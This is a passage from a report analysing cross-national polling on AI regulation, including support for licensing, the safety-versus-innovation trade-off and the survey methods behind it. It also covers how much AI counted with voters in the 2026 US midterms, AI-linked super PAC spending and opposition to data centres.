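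Evidence of Australians' general attitudes to AI is easier to find than evidence of their views on specific rules. Minderoo's *Safe AI Campaign Research Report* (2026), published by a foundation that campaigns on AI safety, reports that 46% of Australians think the risks of AI outweigh the benefits. Their main concerns are jobs, privacy and criminal misuse. In the previous six months, nearly six in ten had seen an image or video that they could not identify as real or AI-generated, yet more Australians were using AI every day.

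The 46% is a poor guide to support for regulation. In Britain, about half of adults see more risks than benefits in AI, but 85% chose strong laws in Diffusion's survey. People who expect AI to do more good than harm may still want safety rules, just as people who like flying want aircraft inspections. Australian support for mandatory testing could therefore be much higher than 46%, and support for a licence could be higher or lower.

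The table lists the poll questions that come closest to asking about a licence. "Not assessed" means that a country's own polls still need review and may include such a question. The same applies to Eurobarometer, the European Commission's regular opinion survey.

| Country | Nearest item to a licence | Result | Date | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | A licensing regime (ControlAI) | 71% support | January 2025 | Names licensing, but the sponsor is a campaign group and published no full wording |
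| Britain | Powers to investigate, audit and halt risky systems (Stone) | 78% for, 10% for voluntary management | December 2025 | Full wording and a forced choice, but an opt-in panel and a weak alternative |
| Britain | A government regulator has found the AI acceptable (Sippy and colleagues) | 58% on the left, 55% on the right | October–November 2024 | Probability sample, but about comfort with AI, not support for a law |
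| Britain | An agency like the medicines regulator (Public First) | 62% support | March 2023 | Close to drug approval, but early and unclear about the agency's powers |
| Australia | None; the risks of AI outweigh the benefits (Minderoo) | 46% agree | February 2026 | Campaign sponsor, and no bearing on any particular rule |
| European Union as a whole, Germany, France, Canada, Japan, South Korea, India | Not assessed | – | – | – |

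These rows cannot be used to rank countries, because the ranking would mostly reflect differences in the questions. People also answered at different dates and under different laws. The four British results alone range from 55% to 78% over less than three years. Differences in national attitudes to AI could also affect the answers. Dreksler and colleagues found that people in India are often more optimistic about AI than people in Britain or the United States, so the same support for a licence might reflect fear in one country and confidence in the government in another.

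## What surveys that ask the same question in several countries show

When the polling company YouGov asked the same question in Britain and Australia in 2025, support for regulation was almost the same in both countries. YouGov researchers English, Posthofen and colleagues report that 78% of Britons and 76% of Australians thought effective government regulation was more important than letting AI develop freely, even if regulation slowed development. Comparing two separate surveys that asked different questions makes Britain look much keener on regulation. Diffusion found that 78% of British adults preferred government powers over risky AI systems to voluntary management by companies, while Minderoo found that 46% of Australians thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits.

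To compare countries, a pollster has to give everyone the same question and answer options at about the same time. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, Americans' support for oversight varied by 19 points across questions put to the same people. The gap between Britain and Germany in YouGov's study is also 19 points, so different wording in two national polls could easily create or hide a gap that large.

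### What a common questionnaire cannot fix

Political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg ran the study that comes closest to comparing what kind of AI rules people want. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country. Their report, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, also documents several problems that remain when everyone answers the same questionnaire.

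Translation may change how people understand a question. Lundgren and Tallberg wrote their questions in English, and professional translators put them into each country's official languages. The usual words for safety in German (*Sicherheit*) and Portuguese (*segurança*) also mean security, so a question about safety may make a German or a Brazilian think of crime or national defence, especially in a survey about AI in policing and warfare.

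People in different countries also use answer scales differently. When respondents rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation, the average was 5.59 in China, 5.54 in the UK, 5.40 in the US, 5.30 in Germany, 5.28 in Brazil, 5.07 in South Africa and 4.77 in India. But Chinese respondents later gave higher ratings than anyone else to every kind of regulation, including kinds with opposite aims. Lundgren and Tallberg think this probably reflects how they use scales, not stronger support. The 0.1 difference between Americans and Germans therefore means little. Asking respondents to choose between two proposals avoids the problem, because they can't pick both.

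The samples are a more serious weakness. Lundgren and Tallberg used the online panels of a company called Dynata, which had few members with little schooling. People in the lowest education group made up only 3% of the British sample, 4% of the South African and 5% of the Indian. Dynata weighted them up to their share of the population, so some individuals counted more than 16 times as much as the average respondent. The cost in precision is approximately

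design effect = 1 + (standard deviation of the weights / average weight)²

For India this gives 1 + 2.39² ≈ 6.7, so the 2,060 interviews are about as precise as a simple random sample of 310. The equivalent is also about 310 for South Africa's 2,026 interviews, about 440 for Britain's 2,029, and about 1,960 for Germany's 2,010. Weighting also can't represent people who are missing from the sample altogether. An Indian with little schooling who takes online surveys may have little in common with one who has no internet connection, and Dynata's weights did not adjust for whether people lived in the countryside.

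Some studies recruit people differently from country to country. Ipsos (2025) surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of 21 countries. It drew its American respondents from KnowledgePanel, whose members it recruits at random, but elsewhere it used ordinary online panels and "river sampling", which recruits people as they browse the web. Any difference between Americans and other respondents in that study could therefore be partly due to how they were recruited.

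Demographic differences between countries can also look like differences in national attitudes. In Lundgren and Tallberg's sample, older people, more educated people and people with higher incomes were more likely to want AI regulated, and 44% of South Africans were under 35, compared with 28% of Britons. Accounting for such traits and for people's views of AI cuts the gap between the two countries in agreement that AI requires regulation by about half, from 0.47 points to 0.24. South Africans are less supportive overall, but part of the reason may be that they are younger and fewer of them have a university degree.

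The same question can refer to different circumstances in different countries. Germans, for example, answer questions about regulation with the EU's AI Act already in place. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of attitudes to military AI in nine countries, hypothesizes that trust in Russia, the United States or China matters most where relations with that power affect a country's immediate security. Finns and Spaniards could therefore answer the same question about AI weapons with different threats in mind.

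### Safety or innovation in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg's main evidence comes from a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between policies whose features vary at random. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. Every proposal had three features:

- It would strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI".
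- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop it.
- It would apply at either the national or the international level.

The features varied at random, so proposals for safety and proposals for innovation were equally likely to come from a government or to appear first on the screen. If people chose one kind more often, its aim must have been the reason.

Across the seven countries, respondents chose about 56% of the safety proposals they saw and 44% of the innovation proposals, a gap of 12 points. This understates how often people preferred safety when they had to decide. In many pairs both proposals had the same aim, so whichever one a respondent chose, that aim won once and lost once. The survey never showed two identical proposals, which leaves 56 possible pairs, and the two aims differ in 32 of them, or four-sevenths. If *s* is the share who chose safety in those pairs,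 then

gap = 4/7 × ( *s* − (1 − *s*) )

The unrounded gap of 12.5 points implies that respondents chose the safety proposal about 61% of the time when the other proposal was for innovation.

The table uses the same calculation for each country. The other columns show the percentage-point gap in how often people chose each kind of proposal, with its margin of error. A minus sign means people preferred the alternative.

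| Country | Safety over innovation | Share choosing safety when the aims differed | Government over technology firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 ± 2.4 | 69% | 5.2 ± 3.0 | 3.4 ± 2.9 |
| Germany | 21.0 ± 1.4 | 68% | 5.7 ± 1.5 | 4.2 ± 1.3 |
| United States | 16.8 ± 1.5 | 65% | 2.8 ± 1.5 | 0.4 ± 1.3 |
| South Africa | 14.2 ± 3.4 | 62% | −3.0 ± 3.5 | 7.0 ± 3.1 |
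| Brazil | 9.3 ± 1.8 | 58% | −2.6 ± 1.8 | 4.6 ± 1.6 |
| India | 3.0 ± 3.2 | 53% | 1.6 ± 3.1 | 5.4 ± 2.8 |
| China | 1.3 ± 1.4 | 51% | 10.5 ± 1.5 | −4.0 ± 1.3 |

Safety came out ahead in all six countries other than China, but India's result is just within its margin of error. It is statistically significant without weights, so Indians may well have a slight preference for safety. Whether India counts as a democracy is open to dispute, since the V-Dem research project's classification, which Lundgren and Tallberg use, lists it as an electoral autocracy. The preference is clear in the other five democracies. The British and German results are too close to distinguish, and both are 4 or 5 points above the American one.

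The percentages are shares of choices, not of people. Britain's 69% could mean that about seven in ten people always chose safety, or that everyone chose it about seven times in ten. To check attention, a long question told people to ignore its apparent subject and tick only "radio" and "TikTok", and 39% of respondents overall and 53% of those in India failed. Leaving out those who failed made the preferences slightly stronger, if anything. People also chose the first proposal on the screen 56% of the time, but random assignment kept this from favouring either aim.

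### Who should write the rules

Among the democracies, only Germans, Britons and Americans clearly preferred regulation developed by governments. Brazilians leaned slightly towards technology firms, as did South Africans, though the South African difference could be due to chance. In both countries, people leaned towards firms in questions about the workplace, but not in those about policing or warfare. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people look to private bodies where the state is less able to govern complex technology. Indians may trust both their government and technology companies. In the survey by Poushter and colleagues, 89% of them trusted their country to regulate AI, and Lundgren and Tallberg found that they had even more confidence in technology companies than in their government.

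Americans' preference for rules developed by the government is surprisingly small. When two proposals differed in who would develop them, Americans chose the government's only about 52% of the time. In the AI Policy Institute's poll six months later, respondents preferred government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%, but that question was only about who should lead. In the experiment, firms could develop rules whose stated purpose was to protect people, and many respondents seem to have paid more attention to the purpose than to who developed the rules.

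The regression results for individual countries support this. Against a typical alternative, Americans would choose a national safety proposal from technology firms about 57% of the time, and a national innovation proposal from the government about 43% of the time. The figures for Britain are 57% and 40%. Licensing is a government power, so these results support it less than the safety figures seem to. However, respondents chose who would develop the regulation, not who would enforce it. Someone could want industry engineers to write a standard and officials to refuse models that fail it.

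The preference for government over firms also depended on the topic and when it came up. People showed no clear preference for government when the topic was the workplace. The preference was 3 to 4 points stronger when a topic came second or third in the survey than when it came first, perhaps because respondents had thought more about AI by then. The preference for safety didn't clearly change with the order, and it was similar across topics, at 12 points for the workplace and policing and 14 for warfare.

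This consistency makes it plausible that people would also put safety first for frontier models, but the experiment had no items on these models, their developers or licences. Its questions also left out what safety rules would cost. A proposal to "strengthen people's safety" could mean anything from warning labels to a ban.

Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people's views of AI mattered more than their politics. Those who considered AI risky or unpredictable favoured safety more strongly, while left-wing and right-wing respondents chose similar proposals. This is consistent with the party gap in American polls, because the researchers measured ideology with questions about incomes, public ownership and welfare rather than party affiliation, and combined responses from all seven countries.

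The divide between social groups was larger. People with high education levels, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs favored safety over innovation by 8.5 points less than people with none of these advantages, and favored government over firms by 8.6 points more. Most legislators would belong to the first group, so they may be more willing than their voters to regulate through the state, but less convinced that the purpose should be safety.

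### Regulation even if AI develops more slowly

YouGov's study offers the better comparison of Western countries. It covers almost 25,000 people in 12 countries, mostly from surveys in September and December 2025. Respondents chose whether it was more important that governments "put effective regulations in place", even if this slowed AI development, or that companies could develop technology such as AI freely, even if this meant less regulation. These are the results for the countries with the highest and lowest support for regulation, and for Spain and the United States.

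| Country | Effective regulation | Free development | Chose neither | Regulation, among those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 78% | 8% | 14% | 91% |
| Australia | 76% | 10% | 14% | 88% |
| Spain | 73% | 16% | 11% | 82% |
| United States | 71% | 14% | 15% | 84% |
| Germany | 59% | 19% | 22% | 76% |
| Romania | 55% | 20% | 25% | 73% |

In every country, a majority of the public preferred regulation and less than a quarter preferred free development. The wording raised support for regulation a little, since few people would object to rules that are "effective". Part of the gap between countries comes from differences in how many people chose neither option. Support for regulation is 19 points higher in Britain than in Germany among all adults, but 15 points higher among those who chose one of the two options.

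Spain is a better test of the warning about slower development, because many Britons and Americans would welcome a slowdown. Spaniards were the most positive about AI of any public in the study, with 37% viewing it favourably and 20% unfavourably. In a separate question, 49% thought its benefits outweighed its risks and 18% thought the opposite. Presumably more of them saw slower development as a loss, yet 73% chose regulation. This also confirms that attitudes to AI are a poor predictor of support for rules.

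English and colleagues also asked people outside the United States whether their government, or the EU, should enforce regulations on big technology companies even at the risk of annoying Donald Trump, or go easier on the companies to improve relations with him. Respondents preferred enforcement by 75% to 9% in Britain, 74% to 11% in Australia, 66% to 15% in Canada and 64% to 11% in Germany. The margins were smaller in France (53% to 17%) and Romania (43% to 29%). Trump is unpopular in many of these countries, so some respondents may have chosen enforcement partly because it would annoy him. The question also covered the companies' whole business, not just AI.

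In the summer of 2025, YouGov asked people in nine countries about human extinction, the closest it came to asking about superintelligence. Respondents picked up to three likely causes from a list. An average of 61% chose nuclear war, 40% climate change, 30% a pandemic, 14% the bees dying out and 13% robots or AI. YouGov's conclusion that people seem unlikely to consider AI an existential threat goes too far, because someone who thought AI could cause extinction but considered three other causes more likely could not include it. The survey also predates the intrusions by AI agents in 2026. Still, it suggests that the large majorities for regulation in 2025 did not depend on a widespread fear that AI would cause human extinction.

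### Government decisions on what is safe

*Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025), from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, comes closer to measuring support for government approval. The survey, conducted in April 2025, asked 6,961 people aged 18 to 70 in Brazil, Denmark, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and the United States about six statements on AI regulation. Across the six countries, respondents wanted the government to decide when AI is safe or unsafe, and opposed letting technology companies develop it without government restrictions.

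A tendency to agree with every statement can't explain both results, because people who did so would also have accepted the companies' freedom. The answers show support for some public authority over safety, but not necessarily for a permit, because a government can also decide that a product is unsafe after its release. Respondents also wanted regulation to cover only high-risk systems. A licence for the most powerful models might satisfy them, but some may have been thinking of medical devices or facial recognition. AlgoSoc also reports that many people were ambivalent about how to regulate.

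In this survey, Brazilians and South Africans wanted the government to judge safety, but in Lundgren and Tallberg's, they had no preference for government over firms when choosing who should develop the rules. These findings are compatible if people want companies to contribute their expertise and officials to make the final decision. The surveys' different formats may also explain the contrast, since it is easier to agree that the government should have a role than to choose it over an alternative.

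AlgoSoc also asked people to pick three aspects of life that AI regulation should protect. Human rights came first in all six countries. People in Denmark and the Netherlands put national security ahead of economic well-being, while those in the other four countries did the reverse. People chose technological innovation more often in Japan, South Africa and the United States than in the other three countries. Opponents of a licence might persuade more people there with arguments about innovation, though respondents in all three countries rejected unrestricted development.

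### Enforcement, costs and prohibition

Between June and August 2024, a much larger study, *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance* by Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, asked 45,135 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, India and China about international agreements. It was also a conjoint experiment, with proposals that varied in how many countries would take part (from 40 to 160), who would lead the drafting, what the agreement would focus on, and whether enforcement would be global, multilateral, domestic or absent.

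In preliminary results, people preferred agreements with many members, leadership by the United Nations and some form of enforcement. The preference for enforcement matters most for mandatory safety rules, because it suggests that people prefer enforceable agreements to promises. Every proposal was international, so the study does not show whether Americans prefer international rules to national ones. The broad support for UN leadership is therefore consistent with Lundgren and Tallberg's finding that Americans have no clear preference for international rules.

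The study also found that people worried most often about autonomous weapons and lost jobs, but agreements to protect personal data got the most support. Gallego and colleagues say the reason is unclear and suggest that people may expect governance to work better for data. Campaigners often cite fear of a danger as evidence of support for a law against it, and this result is a good reason to ask people about the law itself.

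A related paper, Gallego and Kuo's *Preferences over AI Regulation*, tested three kinds of argument in the same six countries: the risks of AI, the costs of regulating it, and the alternatives to government. All three could change support for regulation in most countries. In most policy areas, mentioning the costs lowered support the most. American polls that ask about China suggest the same effect, but this study finds it across several countries and with large samples.

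An older experiment, *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology* (Ehret 2022), showed people in Germany, the UK, India, Chile and China pairs of algorithms and asked which of the two should be prohibited. The algorithms differed in how they affected jobs, how they treated personal data, whether they discriminated, and how easy they were to understand. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each feature changed the chance that people would choose to prohibit an algorithm, compared with one without that feature.

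| Feature | Germany | UK | Chile | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk of unemployment for people like the respondent | +15 | +11 | +11 | +7 |
| Creates new jobs | −13 | −14 | −9 | −7 |
| Collects personal data without consent | +22 | +14 | −3 | +8 |
| Discriminates | +17 | +10 | +9 | +2 |

Chile's result for personal data and India's for discrimination could easily be due to chance. India's unemployment figure is for a "somewhat high" risk. Jobs mattered in every country surveyed, while privacy and discrimination mattered much more to Germans and Britons than to Indians. Ehret cautiously takes this as support for the theory that people in richer countries care more about such principles.

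The experiment cannot show how many people wanted to prohibit anything, because respondents had to prohibit one algorithm in each pair even if they would have allowed both. The samples were small, with 932 people in all, and came from volunteer panels in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. The Indian sample was 70% male, with an average age under 30. The experiment's value depends mostly on whether later, larger studies find the same differences.

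### Differences that appear more than once

Britain consistently ranks at or near the top in support for regulation. Among the democracies in Lundgren and Tallberg's study, it had the highest average agreement that AI requires regulation and the largest preference for safety. It also led YouGov's tables on AI and big technology companies. The two studies used different panels and question formats, so the British result probably isn't due to one pollster's methods. Australia was almost level with Britain in YouGov's study but wasn't included in the others.

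Indians seemed less concerned about harm than Britons or Germans in two studies. They had a much weaker preference for safety in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, and in Ehret's they reacted less strongly to unemployment, data collection without consent and discrimination. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both studies relied on volunteers who take surveys online, and the results can't be generalized to Indians who don't. A survey with interviews in people's homes would be most useful in India, because the country has a large population and is adopting technology rapidly.

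Germany's rank varies between surveys. Germans were among the most protective in both experiments, and they favoured safety over innovation more strongly than Americans did. But in YouGov's study, only 59% of Germans put regulation ahead of free development, compared with 71% of Americans. In *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) asked 1,800 Germans and 1,756 Americans what AI systems' outputs should be like. Americans were also more supportive than Germans of every goal in that survey, including accuracy, safety and less bias.

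There are several possible explanations. Americans in that survey may have used the top of the scale more freely, since they were more supportive of every item. Germans already live under the AI Act and may have taken YouGov's question as asking for more rules, although the Act also applies in Spain, where support was 14 points higher. German industry's economic troubles could also make slower development less appealing, and Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment didn't mention a slowdown. No study has varied these factors separately, so it remains uncertain which country is more in favour of AI regulation.

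## How much the issue counts when people vote

Large majorities can favour AI regulation without giving legislators much reason to pass it. People who support a proposal in a survey may not vote for a candidate who backs it if they prefer another candidate on taxes, abortion or immigration. A popular policy affects the outcome of few elections when the issue has low salience, meaning that it counts for little with people, especially when they vote.

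Suppose a candidate backs a licensing bill. Some of the bill's supporters switch to the candidate, and some of its opponents switch away:

net change in votes = ( *f* × *a* ) − ( *o* × *b* )

A candidate who backs a popular bill can still lose votes if opponents are more likely than supporters to change their vote because of it. Suppose 80% of voters favour a bill and 10% oppose it, but only 1 in 100 supporters switch, compared with 1 in 10 opponents. The candidate gains 0.8 points and loses 1 point. Nobody has measured these switching rates for an AI licence, so pollsters rely on cruder signs of how much the issue matters to voters.

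Even an issue that matters to voters helps them little in choosing between candidates who seem alike on it. Pew Research Center found in July 2026 that 51% of American adults agreed with neither party on AI policy.

### Problems that people name themselves

The most demanding measure is how many people name an issue, in their own words, as the country's most important problem. Gallup (2026) asks American adults this question every month. In its July survey of 1,200 people, 28% named the government or poor leadership, 12% immigration and 11% the cost of living. Less than 1% gave answers that Gallup classed as "advancement of computers/technology", the nearest category to AI. From January to July 2026, that category reached 1% only in April.

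Gallup has no separate category for AI, so someone who feared losing a job to it may have been counted under unemployment. The question also misses issues that people care about but don't think of first. With 1,200 interviews, a rise from 0.3% to 0.8% would mean about six more people, too few for Gallup's list to detect early growth in concern about AI.

Few figures show how much AI matters to voters in other democracies. In Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026), which reports answers to an open question from 107 countries and areas, the main concerns were the economy, work, governance and safety (presumably crime and violence, not AI). According to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026), Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people in each country between March and October 2025. Politics came first in the United States and only eight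 other countries, and only Taiwan had a clearly higher share naming it. Comparable figures for AI alone don't seem to exist for Britain, Germany or Japan. The best British evidence measures strength of feeling. In Diffusion's survey, 44% strongly preferred that the government have powers over risky AI systems, but respondents did not weigh AI against the health service or the cost of living.

### Ranked lists and ratings

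AI still ranks low in most surveys that give people a list of issues, even though a list reminds them of issues they might not have thought of. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026), a Semafor article, reports a September survey of 1,502 registered American voters in which AI came last of 13 issues they cared about. A new organisation launched by Alex Bores commissioned the survey. Bores, a New York legislator, had just lost a race for Congress in which the AI industry campaigned against him. He would have gained from a high ranking, which makes the low one more convincing. Half of the same voters said AI was moving too fast.

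Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked AI 29th out of 39 issues, but found that it had risen in importance more than any other issue over the past year. Navigator Research found that the share of respondents who put AI among their top five issues for the president and Congress almost doubled between August and October.

The length of the list affects such results. In the Center Square's October poll, voters picked their top three from 21 issues, two more than in March, and each added issue gives them another alternative to AI. Rowland (2026), in *Inflation Tops US Voter Concerns, National Debt Near The Bottom*, reports that 46% chose inflation and 13% chose the national debt and government spending. Karlyn Bowman, a public opinion specialist, attributed the difference to people feeling prices directly, while government debt is "more abstract". The risk that a future model evades human control is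 at least as abstract as government debt.

AI looks more important when people rate each issue separately. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters said AI was very important to their vote, which put it 11th of 16 issues.

| Very important to the vote, October 2026 | Backing Democrats | Backing Republicans | All voters |
|---|---|---|---|
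| Economy | 88% | 82% | 84% |
| Health care | 82% | 53% | 68% |
| Immigration | 53% | 72% | 59% |
| Abortion | 49% | 43% | 46% |
| Guns | 40% | 54% | 45% |
| AI | 54% | 34% | 44% |
| How large the federal government is | 35% | 57% | 43% |
| Climate and environment | 66% | 15% | 41% |

On this measure AI is about level with abortion and gun policy, which have decided many people's votes for decades. But respondents didn't have to choose between issues and could call all 16 very important. The party split is also a problem for supporters of a federal law. Only 34% of Republican voters gave AI the top rating, although 61% wanted stricter regulation in the Reuters/Ipsos poll taken at about the same time. Republican legislators could reasonably conclude that most of those who want stricter regulation would forgive a vote against the law.

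### Strong opinions and hypothetical candidates

Some of the public support for AI regulation is strong. In Verasight's June survey, 45% of Americans strongly supported a federal power to block risky AI systems. In May, Fox News asked voters how urgent it was for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 40% answered "extremely" and 37% "very". But people who feel strongly about AI can feel even more strongly about other issues, such as petrol prices. A large "strongly support" share therefore doesn't show that people will vote on an issue, though campaigners often treat it as a sign that they will.

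Some pollsters ask about candidates. *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), compiled by the campaign group Public Citizen, includes a January 2024 AI Policy Institute poll in which 76% of voters, including 71% of Republicans, said they would prefer a local candidate who supports regulating AI because the risks are so large. The question didn't mention the candidate's party or other views, so it was close to asking whether people like regulation. Harbath, in *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, reports that 81% of voters considered it essential or important for presidential candidates in 2028 to have a clear plan for "AI regulation and job protection". Because this question combined two issues, voters who cared only about jobs would also have agreed.

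Polling only competitive seats doesn't show how much the issue counts when people vote, either. The AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (April 2026) reports two online surveys of likely voters. The first covered 2,830 people in ten toss-up House districts from 17 to 21 January, and the second covered 3,969 people in eight states with competitive Senate races from 2 to 8 February. In both, 81% preferred regulatory guardrails, while 8% in the districts and 6% in the states preferred no regulation. In the Senate states, 55% were more concerned about AI's risks and 19% were more excited about its potential growth.

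These results matter because an unpopular position is most dangerous to a candidate in a close race, and the surveys found no sign that supporting regulation was unpopular. But the surveys again compared regulation only with no regulation at all. Neither result measures how many people would switch candidates, so the 81% doesn't show how much AI affects votes.

A conjoint experiment on candidates comes closest to measuring whether voters would switch candidates over AI rules. It works like the experiments on policies, but respondents choose between invented politicians. A pollster can then compare how often people choose the same kind of candidate with and without support for an AI licence. The experiment would show, for example, whether Republicans still choose a Republican who opposes the licence. The sample would have to be large, because a shift of 2 points can decide a close race. By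 the formula used earlier for the China question, detecting a change from 50% to 52% takes about 9,800 choices for each version, though one respondent can make several. No pollster appears to have published such an experiment on frontier AI rules.

### Jobs, children and data centres

Voters who care about AI are often thinking of something other than the safety of frontier models, such as AI's effects on the economy or on children. In Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public's Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026), half of the 5,062 adults surveyed from 28 September to 4 October were very concerned about AI's role in the economy. The survey also found that 48% were very concerned about people who want work being unable to find it, up from 29% in October 2022. In a February 2026 Echelon Insights poll collected by Public Citizen, 86% of parents thought the law should make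 chatbots warn minors before showing them content on violence, self-harm or abuse.

Legislators can respond to all of this without licensing AI developers. They can pay for worker retraining, restrict chatbots for children, or let towns refuse data centres. A politician who did all three could campaign as tough on AI and still oppose requiring government approval for frontier models.

Opposition to data centres only partly reflects concern about AI itself. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 adults, in which 65% opposed building data centres in their communities. Asked for their reasons, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Another 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry, including one person who wanted AI "proven safe before any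 massive full scale deployment".

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) that data centres stand for people's fear of being replaced by AI as well as for rising energy prices. The exit polls offer some support for this, because voters who expected AI to do more harm than good were more likely to oppose a local data centre. The two opinions may well reinforce each other. But a moratorium on construction would satisfy people living near a planned data centre without stopping the developer from releasing a dangerous model trained elsewhere.

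### Two funding networks

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were the first national American elections with large, organised spending on both sides of AI regulation. Most of the money was spent by two networks of super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates. One network, Leading the Future, wants light federal regulation in place of differing state laws, while the other, Public First (unrelated to the polling company of the same name), wants stricter rules.

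The table combines funding figures from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) with spending and results from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, investors in AI companies; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president | Anthropic, which gave half of what Public First Action raised |
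| Money raised | $125 million | $80 million, by Public First Action |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |

Industry money went to both sides, since Anthropic, a frontier developer, backed the side that wanted stricter rules. That side also spent more. Both sides spent little compared with Elon Musk, who spent over $445 million on the elections, and the cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake, which spent $166 million.

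Leading the Future had a success rate of at least 85%, compared with 59% for Public First, but it backed many candidates in safe seats. A committee that gave only to such candidates could see nearly all of them win without changing a vote. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, citing WIRED, reports that most of the Leading the Future network's candidates in competitive races lost.

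The two largest AI networks concentrated on primaries, where fewer people vote and many candidates are little known. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes an analysis of federal records by The Intercept, published five days before the election. It found that the networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, while only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The Intercept says they cut back once they saw how the public felt about AI and data centres. Leading the Future says primary spending does more to make candidates known and to shape their approach to AI policy (UA.News, *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*), and both explanations could be true.

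### What happened to the candidates

The most expensive contest over AI regulation was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Bores, the candidate most closely identified with AI safety, had written New York's law on frontier AI. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him and Public First spent $15 million to help him, and he lost. The result doesn't show that Manhattan's Democrats opposed his law, because the candidates also differed in their records, allies and views on other issues. There is also no way to know how people would have voted without the $23 million in spending.

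The primary affected later spending. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI employees objected so strongly to the campaign against Bores that Brockman dropped a planned $25 million gift to Leading the Future. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the network had named, said through a spokesperson in October that he would not give again.

Other candidates who had helped write AI laws won. Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law and made that record central to his campaign, won the state's 8th district, one of the ten in the AI Policy Institute's survey. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's 2025 frontier AI law after the governor vetoed his SB 1047, also won a seat. Public First supported both. Their victories show that candidates can win with a record of regulating AI, but not that the record gained them votes.

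Leading the Future's primary wins in Republican areas did not always carry over to the general election. Its advertising helped Laurie Buckhout win a crowded Republican primary in North Carolina, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*, and it supported Aaron Flint in a Montana district that the article called reliably Republican. Both lost in November, as did Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points. AI-linked committees spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million on her, depending on which committees are counted. Guardrails Alliance, a group critical of the industry, spent more than $1 million against Flint and could claim his defeat as a success, but Republicans were losing similar seats all over the country.

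Democrats made data centres a major theme in Texas and Ohio. Gina Hinojosa promised a moratorium on building them and defeated Governor Greg Abbott of Texas. Sherrod Brown attacked Senator Jon Husted of Ohio over tax breaks for data-centre developers and won. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) presents these results as a warning to politicians who side with the AI industry. That may be right about data centres, but the question of whether frontier developers should need a licence did not decide any of the contests it describes.

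### What the exit poll and local votes add

In an NBC exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres, possibly together with AI, "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Nazzaro and Frazin describe the subject as data centres, while Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* describes it as AI and data centres together. Even on the broader reading, the combined 56% could include people who cared only about their electricity bills, so the poll is almost no evidence of how much frontier safety mattered to voters.

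CBS News also reported that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue. This is probably the same result, so it doesn't add independent confirmation. According to NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026), SSRS interviewed tens of thousands of voters for several news outlets, so chance is hardly a concern. But people are poor judges of their own reasons. Someone who always votes Democratic and dislikes data centres may sincerely call them a major factor, even though they would have voted the same way if data centres had not been an issue.

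In The Conversation's survey, 48% of data centre opponents planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. Opponents were still more likely to favour Democrats after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographic traits. This is better evidence than the exit poll, but voters may also have turned against data centres because candidates they already liked did so, and one survey can't show which came first.

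Local ballot measures avoid some of these problems, because people vote on a single policy rather than a candidate. By one count there were 41 measures on restricting data centres in ten states, and the side favouring restrictions won all but one. More than half were in Ohio, and opposition was probably already strong in the towns that held these votes. Still, these measures were the only part of the election in which voters acted directly on a policy related to AI, and the results matched the polls.

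The national result had many other causes. CBS News (2026) describes the election as clearly a referendum on Trump. In the exit poll, most voters thought his tariffs had hurt the economy, his immigration enforcement had gone too far and military action against Iran was wrong. Those who considered the economy bad voted for Democrats. These findings are hard to reconcile with the view of Aidan Yao of the Amundi Investment Institute, who told Reuters, according to the Free Press Journal, that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump. More plausibly, data centres added to an existing swing and perhaps decided a few close races.

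### What legislators believe about their voters

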